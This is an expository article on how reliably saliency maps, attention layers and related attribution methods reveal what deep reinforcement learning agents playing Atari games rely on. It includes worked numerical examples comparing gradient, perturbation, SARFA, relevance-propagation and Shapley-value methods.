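# The reliability of saliency maps for finding what Atari agents attend to

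## What it means to say that an Atari agent attends to something

A saliency map is a heatmap over a neural network's input image that scores each part of the image by its estimated importance to the network's output. People want such maps because nobody can understand a network by reading its parameters directly. The standard network for Atari games has about 1.7 million of these adjustable numbers, and a picture with a few bright patches seems to summarize what they do.

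Most experiments with saliency maps on game-playing agents use Atari 2600 games (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers usually describe the results with phrases such as "the agent attends to the ball" or "the agent focuses on the gap in the bricks". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) objected to this habit in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, concluding that maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but cannot explain its behaviour without further experiments. Whether their objection applies to a particular claim depends on what the claim means by "attends to", and writers on Atari agents use the phrase in at least four ways.

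### From screen to joystick

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, through trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, which in Atari is the change in the game score. Its policy is the rule that sets how likely each action is, given what the agent observes. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven games from the screen image. It outperformed earlier programs on six of them and a human expert on three. The network received only the pixels, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the list of joystick actions. It had no access to the game state, the variables inside the emulator (positions, score, remaining bricks) from which the console draws the screen.

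A raw frame measures 210 × 160 pixels, with a palette of 128 colours. The 2013 system converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 × 84 and crops out an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four of these smaller frames, so the network takes in 28,224 numbers at a time. It needs more than one frame because a still picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, the system used only one frame in every three or four, depending on the game, and repeated its last action in between. When a heatmap is drawn over a full-colour screenshot, it is easy to forget that the network receives the ball as four grey specks in slightly different places.

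The network that processes the stack is convolutional. Small filters slide across the picture, and each produces a grid of numbers that records where its pattern occurs. In the version that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches, the first layer has 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, and the next two layers have 64 filters each. The grid shrinks from 84 × 84 to 20 × 20, then 9 × 9, then 7 × 7. Each cell in the last grids depends on a patch of 36 × 36 input pixels. The next layer has 512 units, each connected to all 3,136 numbers in those grids. Before this layer, each number can still be traced roughly to a part of the screen, but this layer mixes the locations together. No component of the network stores the spot on the screen that decided the move, and a saliency map is an attempt to estimate that spot from outside the network.

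What comes out at the end depends on the type of agent. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the 2013 design, there is one output per action, and each output is a Q-value: the agent's estimate of the reward still to come if it takes that action now. Later rewards count for less. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the quantity to estimate is the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number a little below 1 (0.99 in the agents that Atrey and colleagues trained). The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a share of random moves that make it explore.

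The other common design goes back to Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who called it asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. Two later methods, A2C and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), change the training procedure and usually keep the same arrangement, in which one convolutional body feeds two kinds of output. There is a set of logits, which are raw scores for the actions. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. And there is the state value V(s), a single number for how much reward the agent expects from situation s if it goes on playing as it does. The advantage of an action a is the difference

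A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

or how much better the action is than the average in that situation. Training uses an estimate of the advantage to make good actions more likely, but the network has no output for it.

A saliency map therefore always shows importance to a particular output, and part of the screen can matter to one output but not another. When the ball in Pong has just slipped past the agent's paddle, the state value should drop sharply, but no joystick move makes any difference any more. A map for the state value could then be bright on the ball while a map for the action is dark there. Atrey and colleagues' perturbation maps for Breakout show importance to the choice of action in blue and importance to the estimate of reward in red.

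### The games

Five games supply most of the examples that follow.

- Breakout: the agent slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, with five lives, and can break through the wall so that the ball does its damage on the far side.
- Pong: the agent moves the right-hand paddle against a computer opponent on the left, wins a point when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when it passes its own paddle. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page lists six joystick actions, which come down to moving up, moving down and staying put.
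- Amidar: the agent has to visit every part of a grid while it avoids enemies, and at one point in the game, as the Farama Foundation's *Amidar* page explains, the enemies turn into chickens that it can catch.
- Space Invaders: the agent moves a cannon sideways and shoots at rows of aliens that descend towards it and fire back.
- Ms. Pac-Man: the agent eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase it, and a few larger pills let it eat the ghosts for a short time.

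### Four meanings of "attention"

Some networks contain an attention layer, which computes an explicit weight for each location on the screen. These weights determine how much each location contributes to the later layers. In such networks, "attention" means the weights themselves, which can be read directly. Attention layers are popular for explaining agents. Saulières counts 15 works that derive their maps from attention mechanisms, ten that alter the image and record the effect, and seven that use gradients. The plain DQN and A2C networks have no attention layer, so in this sense they do not attend to anything.

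For those networks, "attention" mostly means brightness on a saliency map. Saulières mentions that saliency maps are also called attention maps, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word this way in its title, although its maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels. This usage is nearly universal. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers, and in all 46, the salient areas stood in for the agent's focus.

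An example from Ms. Pac-Man shows how much the word "focused" can add to what was measured. Saulières reprints a map by Iyer and colleagues for a moment at which the agent moves right, with more salient objects shown darker. He writes in the caption that the agent "focused" on Ms. Pac-Man and on the pills along the right-hand path, but not on the icon for a spare life. Iyer and colleagues measured how far a Q-value shifted when they covered each object with the background colour. That measurement is useful, but it does not show that the agent would have moved anywhere else without the pills.

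Human gaze, by contrast, is where a player's eyes point, as recorded by an eye tracker. People move their eyes because they see sharply only in the middle of their field of view, whereas the agent takes in all 28,224 numbers at once and at the same resolution, so it has no equivalent of gaze. *Attention Trajectories* describes earlier work in which the attention of PPO agents gradually came to resemble human gaze patterns, a trend associated with better play. "Attention" there refers to maps that the researchers made by perturbing the image. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, call eye-tracking a behavioural surrogate and distinguish it from the machine's own computation. This distinction seems right, because a map that agrees with gaze is bright where a competent person would look, but an agent may well play competently by means that no person would use.

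Finally, people say that an agent attends to a feature when they mean that the feature has a causal influence on its actions. It is clearer to say that the agent relies on the feature, which means that its behaviour changes when somebody changes the feature and holds the rest of the game fixed. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. Anyone trying to predict how the agent will cope with a game that looks a little different needs to know what it relies on.

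Some saliency methods come close to this last sense because they also alter something and record the result, but they alter pixels rather than the game's state. Atrey and colleagues point out that the game could not have drawn a blurred or greyed-out patch from any state, and a network's response to such an image may not be well defined. That response may differ from the response to a game in which the object had moved or was never there.

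### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a paper prints a heatmap of Pong with a bright patch on the left, and beneath it the sentence "the agent attends to the opponent's paddle". A reader can take at least three claims away from it:

1. The map reflects the network's computation (fidelity). The pixels of the opponent's paddle do affect the output to the degree that the map shows.
2. The feature changes what the agent does (reliance). Put the opponent's paddle somewhere else, and the agent moves differently.
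3. The agent has learned a concept or a strategy. It knows where the opponent is, say, and aims the ball away from it.

Atrey and colleagues represent the system as a chain from game state to pixels, to the network's logits, to an action, with many successive actions making up behaviour. Fidelity concerns only the link from pixels to the network's output, while reliance concerns the chain from game state to action. A claim about strategy needs the most evidence because it covers behaviour over many frames and in situations the agent has not yet met.

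A hypothetical agent shows how a saliency map can have fidelity without reliance. Suppose that in some frame the agent's logits are 2.0 for moving up, 0.5 for staying put and 0 for moving down. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 74, 16 and 10 per cent. Suppose also that erasing the opponent's paddle lowers every logit by 0.8, to 1.2, −0.3 and −0.8. A map that scores pixels by how far they shift the logits will correctly highlight the paddle, because the network does compute with those pixels. But the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If this happens in every frame and for every position of the paddle, the agent plays exactly as it would without an opponent on the screen. Real networks will seldom shift every logit equally, but a milder form of the effect doesn't require equal shifts. In a DQN, the Q-values can all change by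 different amounts while the best action stays the same.

Now suppose that the map is faithful and the agent also relies on the opponent's paddle, so that it moves its own paddle differently when somebody shifts the opponent's and leaves the ball alone. The claim that the agent has learned to aim past the opponent could still be false. If the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball in this version of Pong, its position indirectly shows where the ball is, and the agent may have learned only to keep its own paddle level with the other one. The opponent's position would then be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts reward during training without being what the task is about.

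An experimenter could find this out by holding the opponent's paddle at the top of the screen while the ball flies low. An agent that aims would move down to meet the ball and return it towards the open space at the bottom. The agent with the shortcut would move its paddle to the top and lose the point. In ordinary play, the two agents might produce similar heatmaps and scores.

An agent can also rely on the ball in every frame while a poor saliency method leaves the ball dark, so a dark region does not prove that the agent ignores what is there.

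Maier and colleagues doubt that fidelity is easy to settle, though it looks the easiest of the three because it concerns only the network and its input. Nobody knows beforehand the true reason for a trained network's decision, so a heatmap can look convincing and be wrong without anyone being able to tell. This is perhaps a little strong, because anyone can inspect every weight in the network, or erase a patch of pixels and read off the new output. But there is no independent account of the computation short enough to compare with a heatmap. Claims about strategy have the further difficulty that people most want to make them. The best-known example in Atari is the claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, which Atrey and colleagues tested by moving the bricks sideways.

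## How a saliency map is computed

Methods for computing saliency maps measure different quantities. Gradient methods calculate how fast an output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Perturbation methods blur or cover part of the image, run the network again and compare the new output with the old one. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer until every pixel has a share. Two methods can therefore put the brightest patch in different places on the same frame even when both are computed correctly.

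### Gradient maps

Close to a given image s₀, a linear function approximates the network's output:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b

Here s is the list of all input numbers, and w contains one weight for each of them. The weight of a pixel is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, calculated at s₀. A large weight means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the output a lot. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 28,224 weights in one backward pass, so a gradient map takes little more computation than a single decision by the agent. Researchers also call a gradient map a Jacobian map, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs.

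Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a network with two separate streams on top of a shared convolutional body. One stream computes the state value and the other the advantage of each action. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (mean advantage over all actions)

This arrangement makes it possible to draw one map for each stream:

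|∂V(s)/∂s| and |∂A(s, a*)/∂s|

where a* is the action with the highest advantage. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright on the road, especially towards the horizon where new cars appear, and also on the score display. The advantage map was mostly dark while the road ahead was empty and lit up when a car was immediately in front. That fits the game, since steering hardly matters on an empty road.

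A plain DQN does not separate state value from the advantage of each action, and its Q-values are mostly state value. Wang and colleagues trained a variant of DQN on the submarine game Seaquest and found that state value averaged about 15, while the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions averaged about 0.04. A gradient map of one Q-value may therefore show mainly what makes the situation good or bad, and very little of why the agent goes left instead of right.

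Gradient maps have another weakness, whichever output is chosen, because a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a unit responds to the ball's brightness up to some level and then stays constant. If the ball is well above that level, the derivative is zero and the ball is dark on the map, even though erasing it would change the decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that the direction in which an output changes fastest need not be visually meaningful. It may be a faint speckle over the whole screen that no game would draw. Judging by eye, they found the Jacobian maps in earlier work generally poor.

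### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change in each pixel with a visible change in a small area. Their agents, trained with A3C, receive one 80 × 80-pixel greyscale frame at a time and keep information about earlier frames in an internal memory. The procedure for one frame I is as follows.

1. Make a blurred copy A of the whole frame, with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 3 pixels.
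2. Choose a location (i, j) and construct a mask M of weights between 0 and 1. The weights are highest at (i, j) and fall off as a bell curve with a variance of 25, which leaves about 61 per cent of the peak at a distance of 5 pixels and 14 per cent at 10.
3. Mix the two pictures pixel by pixel: I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M. The result is blurred around (i, j) and sharp elsewhere.
4. Run the network on I′, with the memory of earlier frames unchanged, and write down the new logits z′.
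5. Score the location by half the squared distance between the old and new logits, summed over all actions a:

S(i, j) = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

They repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 16 × 16 = 256 runs of the network per frame instead of 6,400. They then enlarged the coarse grid of scores to the size of the screen and laid it over the picture. They mapped the state value in the same way, with ½ (V − V′)² as the score.

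Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as uncertainty about where things are. This is a fair description for a large object, but blurring a very small one comes closer to deleting it. A Gaussian blur of this width leaves a single bright pixel on a black background with less than 2 per cent of its brightness. The blur does not change the interior of a large block of uniform colour or a wide stretch of empty background. Such background therefore scores exactly zero, even if the agent is using that open space.

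Since the blur affects only the current frame, the agent may be tracking the ball even if the ball is dark on the map. The memory still contains the ball's earlier positions, from which the network may be able to infer its current one. In one Pong frame, with the ball approaching, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues attributed this to the ball and the opponent moving in a fully predictable way. They also perturbed the memory itself by shrinking all its values by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball touched the paddle, although they concede that any disturbance might have its greatest effect at that moment. With a DQN, which takes in four frames at once, the experimenter has to decide whether to blur the newest frame or all four.

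### A worked example

Suppose that an agent can move up, stay put or move down, and that its logits are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the agent prefers to move up. Blurring region A of the screen changes the logits to 3, 2 and 1. Blurring region B changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0. The scores on the blur map are

A: ½ (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5

B: ½ (1² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.625

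On the heatmap, A is more than twice as bright as B. But blurring A raises all three logits equally, so the probabilities stay at 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Blurring B changes them to 33, 55 and 12 per cent, which makes staying put the most probable action. A reader who assumed that the brighter region explained the move would be wrong.

Using probabilities instead of logits in the formula would reverse the order, with 0 for A and about 0.10 for B. Greydanus and colleagues mention in a footnote that they preferred logits because the maps were sharper, but sharpness is not evidence that the bright areas determine the action.

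Equal shifts like that of region A can occur in practice because the softmax output doesn't depend on the common level of a policy network's logits, so that level can vary with the image. In a DQN, the common level of the Q-values reflects the state value, which in Seaquest was several hundred times larger than the gap between the Q-values of the two best actions. The blur formula will therefore often produce a map of what affects the state value when it is applied to Q-values.

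### Scoring only the chosen action

An older method from image classification, occlusion sensitivity, covers a square patch with a single colour and looks only at the action that the agent chose in the original frame. With q for the score of that action,

S = q(I) − q(I′)

Every pixel under the patch receives this score, and the patch then moves to the next position. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) gives the formula as 1 − q(I′), which differs from this score only by a constant within each frame, so the normalised map is the same.

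Unlike the blur score, this difference can be positive or negative. If covering the regions in the worked example had the same effects as blurring them, region B would score 2 − 1 = 1, because covering it lowers the value of moving up. Region A would score 2 − 3 = −1, because covering it raises that value.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, apply the same subtraction to whole objects. Their program first finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small reference picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and marks the places where the two agree. It then covers one object at a time and computes

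w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where sₒ is the screen without object o. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the estimated reward, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at two runs of the network per object, although one run on the original screen could serve for all of them.

Object-shaped masks avoid a problem with square patches, which may cover half of a ghost and two pills. The resulting map is also easier to read than a cloud of pixels. But somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as an object. The map cannot show that the agent uses a flicker in the border or a digit of the score if nobody has made a template for it.

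The labels "good" and "bad" describe how a feature changes the estimated reward for one action, not whether it favors that action over another. For example, a ghost in a distant corner might lower the Q-values of left and right by the same amount. The map for moving right would then mark the ghost as bad, although the ghost gives the agent no reason to choose one direction over the other.

### SARFA

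Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score for the choice itself, which they call SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). Their leading example comes from chess. The program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen, and White's own queen takes no part in the trap. Removing that queen from the board nevertheless makes White's position much worse, so all of White's moves lose value and the earlier formulas mark the queen as important to the bishop move. Puri and colleagues ask for two properties instead:

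- Specificity: a feature should score high if its removal hurts the chosen action more than the other actions.
- Relevance: a feature should score low if its removal mainly changes the values of other actions.

For specificity, SARFA puts the Q-values through a softmax and measures how much probability the chosen action â loses when the state changes from s to s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

For relevance, it leaves out the chosen action, applies a second softmax to the remaining ones, and compares the result before and after the perturbation. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. With P for the probabilities among the remaining actions before the perturbation and P′ for those after it,

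D = Σ P′(a) ln [P′(a) / P(a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the balance among the other actions stays the same, and it approaches 0 as that balance changes. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low whenever one of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The A3C agents that Puri and colleagues borrowed for their Atari maps have no Q-values, so the calculation must use the logits instead. In the worked example, region A leaves the probability of moving up unchanged, so Δp is 0 and the score is 0. For region B, Δp is 0.665 − 0.331 = 0.334. The split between the other two actions changes from 73 and 27 per cent to 82 and 18 per cent, which gives D = 0.021 and K = 0.98. The score is 2 × 0.98 × 0.334 / (0.98 + 0.334), or about 0.50.

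SARFA implementations should take K from the original paper, because Huber and colleagues give it in their appendix as the divergence itself. With that definition, region B would score only 0.039, region A's score would be undefined (zero divided by zero), and a larger disturbance among the other actions would raise the score instead of lowering it.

A third region, C, shows how SARFA handles the case its relevance term is meant for. Suppose that blurring C leaves the logit for moving up at 2 and the logit for moving down at 0, but raises the logit for staying put from 1 to 3.

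| Blurred region | New logits (up, stay, down) | Preferred action | Blur map | Drop in score of "up" | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | up | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1.5, 0 | stay | 0.625 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 2, 3, 0 | stay | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |

The three formulas rank the regions in three different orders. C scores highest under SARFA, although by the stated criterion of relevance it should score low, because blurring it changes only the value of an action that the agent did not choose. The penalty is mild, so K falls only to 0.85. D has to reach 1 before K drops to one half.

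It is debatable whether the formula or the criterion is at fault here. Region C's score is too high as a measure of what makes moving up valuable, because the region contributes nothing to that value. But the high score is right for a claim about what the agent relies on. Such a claim concerns why the agent moves up instead of staying put, and the agent stays put once region C is blurred.

The softmax causes another problem with a DQN. If two actions have Q-values of 15.04 and 15.00, a gap like the one in Seaquest, a perturbation that swaps these values changes the agent's action. But the probability of the original action drops only from 51 to 49 per cent, and the SARFA score is 0.04. Whether a region looks important therefore depends partly on the scale of the game's rewards.

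Puri and colleagues name three limits of their method, SARFA. It only removes information, so it cannot show that the absence of something matters. It can create states that cannot occur in the game, such as Pong without a paddle. It also tests each feature separately. Their numerical evidence for SARFA comes from chess puzzles. For Atari, they show its maps beside those from other methods and find SARFA's more precise.

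### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation leaves the image alone. It begins with the output score and works backwards, and each unit passes its share on to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, the basic rule for the relevance R is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] Rⱼ

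Suppose a Q-value of 6 comes from two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 2. The first unit got three quarters of its input from the ball and one quarter from the paddle, so it passes 3 to the ball and 1 to the paddle. The second unit got half of its input from each, so it passes 1 to each. The ball ends up with 4 and the paddle with 2, and the total is still 6. The method's main attraction is that it conserves this total, although it does so exactly only if the constant terms in the layers take no share.

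Relevance propagation also needs far fewer runs of the network than a perturbation map, and *Attention Trajectories* describes the resulting maps as typically sharper than gradient maps. But relevance propagation divides up an action's whole score. If two actions have Q-values of 15.04 and 15.00, it distributes 15.04 over the screen for the first, and the total for the second would be nearly the same. To explain why the agent prefers the first action, an experimenter could propagate the difference between the two Q-values instead.

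*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains a recent addition, a way of turning many such maps into one number per object. The procedure starts from the last hidden layer and keeps the units that together hold 90 per cent of the relevance. It makes a separate pixel map for each of these units, adds up the relevance inside the outline of each object, and averages over a fixed set of 50 frames:

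h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ · Rₖ(o)

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k to the output, and Rₖ(o) is the part of unit k's map that falls on object o. One number per object is easier to compare across agents than many heatmaps, and it leaves less room for picking a striking frame. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the numbers must come from a change in the network. The frames must show every object without overlap, which excludes some of the most interesting moments, such as a ghost touching Ms. Pac-Man. The main results were also repeated with gradient and perturbation maps.

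### Hiding several regions together

Changing one region at a time fails when two regions carry the same information. Suppose again that the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball, but that the agent can now read the ball's height from either of them. The agent moves up with a probability of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.3 if both are hidden. Covering either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both are dark on an occlusion map, although the agent's action depends on seeing at least one of them.

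RISE, one of the general methods that Huber and colleagues applied to Atari, deals with this by hiding many regions at random. It generates N masks in which each cell of a coarse grid stays visible with probability p, multiplies the image by each mask, and scores a pixel x by

S(x) = (1/pN) Σ q(I × Mᵢ) Mᵢ(x)

which is approximately the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. In the Pong example, with p at one half and the probability of moving up as the output, the ball and the opponent's paddle would each score 0.9 and an unimportant pixel 0.75. LIME, another general method, divides the image into segments of similar pixels, blanks out different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from the segments that remain. The weights of this model become the scores.

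Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, give an exact rule for dividing the credit. Imagine that the features become visible one after another, and note how much the output changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders. With F for the set of all features, n for their number, and v(C) for the output when only the features in C are known,

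φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i. In the Pong example, whichever of the two objects appears first raises the probability by 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore gets 0.3.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extend their conference paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) into a general account for agents. They base it on four conditions. First, the values add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known. Second, if two models are added together, their values are added too. Third, two features that make the same difference in every combination get the same value. Fourth, a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, which keeps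 unused parts of the screen dark in a heatmap. Beechey and colleagues write that the fourth condition follows from the others, but this cannot be right, because dividing the total equally among all features satisfies the first three and still gives credit to a feature that has no influence.

Beechey and colleagues also separate three things a person may want to explain about an agent: its behaviour (the probability of an action), its outcomes (the reward it actually collects), and its predictions of those outcomes. A saliency map for the state value explains a prediction, so if that prediction is wrong, the map does not show what the agent's reward will depend on.

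Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for Atari frames because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The 256 locations of a blur map would require about 10⁷⁷ runs of the network, whereas ten objects would require only 1,024. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers estimates that require less computation.

The other obstacle is that a network needs a complete image, so unknown features have to be filled in with something. One common approach draws them from values that occur together with the known features. If the opponent's paddle follows the ball, this approach uses the visible ball to put the missing paddle back roughly where it was, so the ball can receive credit even if the network uses only the paddle. Another approach draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. This gives credit only to pixels that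 the network uses, but it tests the network on combinations of features that may never occur in the game.

### Choices that change the picture

Each saliency method has several settings, which researchers often adjust by hand until the map looks reasonable. This favours maps that agree with their expectations. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings across several methods and picked those that scored best on a numerical test of fidelity, within a limit of three seconds per map.

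The size of the patch determines which objects a map can tell apart. When the ball is 5 pixels from the paddle, a blur mask centred on the paddle still blurs the ball at 61 per cent of full strength. The two objects are hardest to separate just before contact, when a reader would most like to know which of them matters. A very small patch, however, may leave enough of a large object visible for the network to respond as before. Each piece of a brick wall can then look unimportant even if the wall as a whole matters.

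The fill also matters. Greydanus and colleagues avoided grey squares because a square adds new edges and a new colour, which the network may respond to. A black fill is close to the background in most Atari games, so it comes nearer to deleting an object, but on a bright background it adds a new one. Huber and colleagues found that the measured fidelity of a map depended heavily on whether the test used a fill similar to the one used to make the map, and blurring did not remove this dependence.

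A score that covers all actions can be high for a region that does not affect the agent's move. If a blur changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, 0 and 1, the blur map gives the region a score of 1, although only the two rejected actions have swapped places. A score based only on the chosen action avoids this, but is not enough in Pong, where a perturbation can replace the chosen joystick action with another that moves the paddle in the same way. The region then scores high on the blur map, the occlusion map and SARFA.

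Whether a map is computed for the policy or the state value can matter more than which method is used. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most important to the policy were generally very different from those most important to the state value. In the maps Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while the other methods regularly did. The score display helps in judging how the game is going but is little help in choosing a move, so this difference would be expected if the other methods' maps largely reflect state value.

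The last step, which is easy to overlook, is normalising the scores for display. Many programs stretch the scores of each frame so that the highest becomes fully bright. A frame in which each region has at most a tiny effect on the logits then looks as striking as one in which a single patch decides the move, and a video made this way hides how much the effect varies over time. For signed scores, the result also depends on how negative values are displayed. In the occlusion map of the worked example, A has a score of −1, B has 1 and the unimportant background has 0. Stretching these from lowest to highest makes A black, B white and the background medium grey, so the background looks more important than A. Using absolute values makes the background black and A and B equally bright. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only B visible.

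## Reading attention layers and comparing them with human gaze

Every map described so far comes from a calculation added after training, with settings such as the patch size and the fill. An attention layer computes its weights for the screen locations as part of choosing the action, but these weights may not fully explain the choice.

### Two agents with attention layers

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent that receives all its information about the current frame through such a layer. It processes a frame as follows.

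1. Convolutional layers, followed by a layer with memory, turn the colour frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations with 128 numbers for each.
2. The network splits these numbers into a short "key" and a longer "value", and appends a fixed code for the location's position to both.
3. A second memory, which also chooses the actions, produces four "queries" from its state at the previous step. A query is a list of numbers as long as a key.
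4. For each query q, the network computes a weight for every location i from its key kᵢ. The softmax makes the 540 weights add up to 1:

Aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

5. It averages the values vᵢ with these weights, and the result, Σ Aᵢvᵢ, goes to the second memory.

Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 games and measured its scores as percentages of a human reference score. Its median score was 407.1 per cent, against 284.5 per cent for a plain network without attention and 45.0 per cent for a network with memory but no attention. Results varied widely by game. The attention agent scored 546.5 per cent in Seaquest, where the plain network scored 8.5 per cent, but only 12.3 per cent in Chopper Command, where the plain network scored 5,885.2 per cent.

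In most games, the attention weights were high on the player's own figure, on enemies and on the score display. In Ms. Pac-Man, they formed a trail along the corridors ahead, which Mott and colleagues interpreted as the agent scanning possible routes. In Breakout, they acted like a tripwire, concentrated at one point on the ball's path shortly before the paddle moved.

Mott and colleagues also pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest picture where and when none appears in training. The attention weights rose on the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. Since the fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent relies on fish, but weaker evidence that the map is reliable, because an agent without an attention layer might have fired too.

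Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, wanted to produce a saliency map without lowering the agent's game score. They inserted a small module into a standard PPO agent, between the convolutional layers and the layer that mixes all locations. The module computes a weight for each location from the picture alone, using ln(1 + eˣ), so the weights are positive but need not add up to 1. The network then multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight.

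The experiments covered six games, with five agents trained per game. One version, Sparse, scored about as well as the unmodified network or better, with 624 against 618 points in Breakout and 5,421 against 4,874 in Ms. Pac-Man. Its maps are coarse because the grid has only 7 × 7 locations. A second version, Dense, has a finer grid and gives much crisper maps, but they come from a different and usually worse agent. Dense scored lower than the unmodified network in five of the six games, with 866 points against 6,949 in BeamRider.

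When the Dense agent completed a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout, its map brightened at the tunnel's end. Nikulin and colleagues took this to suggest that the agent regards shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. The Sparse agent's map stayed bright over the area where it had already destroyed many bricks, and they speculated that this agent has no concept of a tunnel and aims where it has hit before. However, each map is compatible with both explanations. In Seaquest, the Dense agent's map brightened around the oxygen bar as the supply ran low, and the submarine then rose to refill.

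### Why a weight is not an influence

A location's contribution depends on its content as well as its weight. Suppose that an agent has only two locations and that its logit for moving left is a weighted sum of what they contain. Location A shows the paddle. It has a weight of 0.9, and its content is worth 0.1 to the logit. Location B shows the ball, with a weight of 0.1 and content worth 5. The contributions are

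A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

B: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The paddle is nine times as bright as the ball on the attention map, but the ball contributes more than five times as much as the paddle. Because of mismatches like this, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a paper on language models, recommends measuring the size of the weighted content instead of the weight. This is a better measure, but large content may still raise the logits of all actions equally without changing the agent's choice.

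The contribution of a location also doesn't show what would happen without it. If the weights have to add up to 1, as in the agent of Mott and colleagues, removing the paddle gives the ball a weight of 1 and raises the logit from 0.59 to 5, because the paddle contributes little but takes up weight that would otherwise go to the ball. Removing the ball lowers the logit to 0.1. In a real agent, further layers process the weighted average, so the only way to find the effect of a location is to change it and run the network again.

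With the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues give, each location in the attention layer combines information from a patch of about 36 × 36 pixels of the current frame, and neighbouring locations are only 8 pixels apart. The ball therefore falls within the patches of some 20 locations, and the attention weight could peak at any of them. The memory layer spreads information further, by one location per step. After 26 steps, or less than two seconds of play, a location at the bottom of the screen can hold information from the top. Nikulin and colleagues draw each weight over the whole patch that feeds its location, which makes the map blurrier but gives a more accurate picture of where the information could have come from.

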